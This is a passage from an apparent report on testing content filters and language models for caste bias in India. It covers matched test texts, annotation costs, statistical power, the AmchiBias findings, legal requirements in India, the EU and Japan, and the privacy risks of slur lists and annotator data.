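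Swapping names does not work for every kind of abuse. The broom comment loses its meaning if the graduate is a Brahmin. For coded references, people who know the communities would have to write a separate insult for each group and judge whether the insults are equally severe.

Every text should also appear in the scripts people use, including Hindi in Latin letters. Translation alone is not enough. *AmchiBias* (2026) measured stereotypes in language models with matched sentences in English and Konkani, the language of Goa. In English, all five models chose caste stereotypes more often than not, 53.5 to 67.3 per cent of the time. In Konkani, three models built for Indian languages chose them 43.6 to 51.5 per cent of the time. The paper suggests this is because Konkani speakers have their own names for castes, which rarely appeared in those models' training data.

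The annotators should include members of the targeted communities, and the results should show misses and false flags separately for each group. A test covering five groups and three ways of writing, with 400 harmful and 400 harmless texts for each combination, would need 12,000 texts. If three annotators each checked every text at a rate of 60 an hour, they would work 600 hours in total. At Tattle's hourly rate, that is 720,000 rupees, or about $8,100. Writing the texts would cost more, but money is not a convincing reason for a large company to avoid such a test.

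### How large a gap 400 cases can reveal

Suppose a filter misses 80 of 400 hateful texts about Muslims (20 per cent) and 92 of 400 about Dalits (23 per cent). A gap this size could easily arise by chance, because another 400 texts of the same kind would give slightly different results.

The usual test compares the gap with its standard error, which is the square root of 2r(1 − r)/400, where r is the average miss rate. Here r is 0.215 and the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. By convention, researchers treat a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error, since chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in 20. This gap is 3 points and would have to be at least 5.7 to pass. The table shows the smallest gap that passes this test at different miss rates.

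| Misses in the comparison group | Fewest misses that show a worse result for Dalits | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 400 (5%) | 34 of 400 (8.5%) | 3.5 points |
| 80 of 400 (20%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 6 points |
| 200 of 400 (50%) | 228 of 400 (57%) | 7 points |

A true gap of 6 points would still go undetected about half the time, because random variation in the sample can make the measured gap smaller. A true gap from a miss rate of 20 per cent has to be about 8.5 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

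Matched texts make it possible to detect smaller gaps. Suppose the filter misses 80 sentences in their Muslim version and 94 in their Dalit version, and 70 of these are the same sentences. It therefore misses 24 sentences only when they name Dalits and 10 only when they name Muslims. If the group made no difference, these 34 sentences should split roughly evenly, and a split this lopsided would happen about one time in 40. The ordinary test would not detect this gap of 3.5 points.

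Both calculations assume that the texts are reasonably independent. Four hundred sentences made from 20 templates contain less information than 400 that people wrote separately. Testers who compare many groups also need a stricter standard, because ten groups give 45 comparisons, and about two would show a significant difference by chance even if the filter treated everyone alike. Very small samples are of little use. In *AmchiBias*, two models chose the stereotype in 83.3 per cent of the English sentences about religion, but 12 sentences were too few to rule out chance.

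### Whether the law requires a test

None of the main platform and AI laws in India, Japan or the European Union, as adopted, expressly requires companies to test their systems for caste bias.

India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require large social media companies to review certain automated tools for accuracy, fairness and any tendency towards bias and discrimination. But this requirement is part of a rule about detecting sexual abuse material and copies of content already removed, so it may not cover hate speech filters. Amendments in February 2026 dealt mainly with labelling AI-generated content and removing illegal posts faster.

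The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights every year, including risks from their moderation systems. These rights include freedom from discrimination, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists "social origin" and "birth" among the forbidden grounds. Both terms could reasonably cover caste, but a platform could submit an assessment that never mentions it. The EU's AI Act phases in rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. These rules require developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but they don't name caste either.

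Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI relies on cooperation and sets no fines, and the 2016 Act on Buraku discrimination places no duties on companies that build filters.

### Risks of publishing lists and recording caste

People can learn new insults from a public slur list, and abusers can use it to see which words a filter will catch and choose others. Uli's list is openly available, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2024), which maintains a registry of open technology, notes that moderation teams may use it.

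The added danger is probably small for words that are already common, since contributors collected them from abuse that people had received. It is greater for a little-known local insult, which a list could spread to another region. But if the list were secret, small organisations could not use it and members of the targeted communities could not correct it. The words would also be hard to hide in a browser plugin that has to match them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the common entries and share the rarer ones only with people who explain why they need them. Testers should also keep part of any caste test private, or developers may train their models on it.

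Recording annotators' castes is harder to do safely. Researchers need this information to find out whether Dalit annotators recognise abuse that others miss, but the groups are often tiny. The Uli dataset replaces annotators' names with codes, yet only five or six people worked in each language, and its paper lists nearly all of them as co-authors. If the data also gave each annotator's caste, a reader who knew one of them could probably work out which labels were theirs. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting more annotators, letting them decline to state their caste, and publishing only totals for each group.
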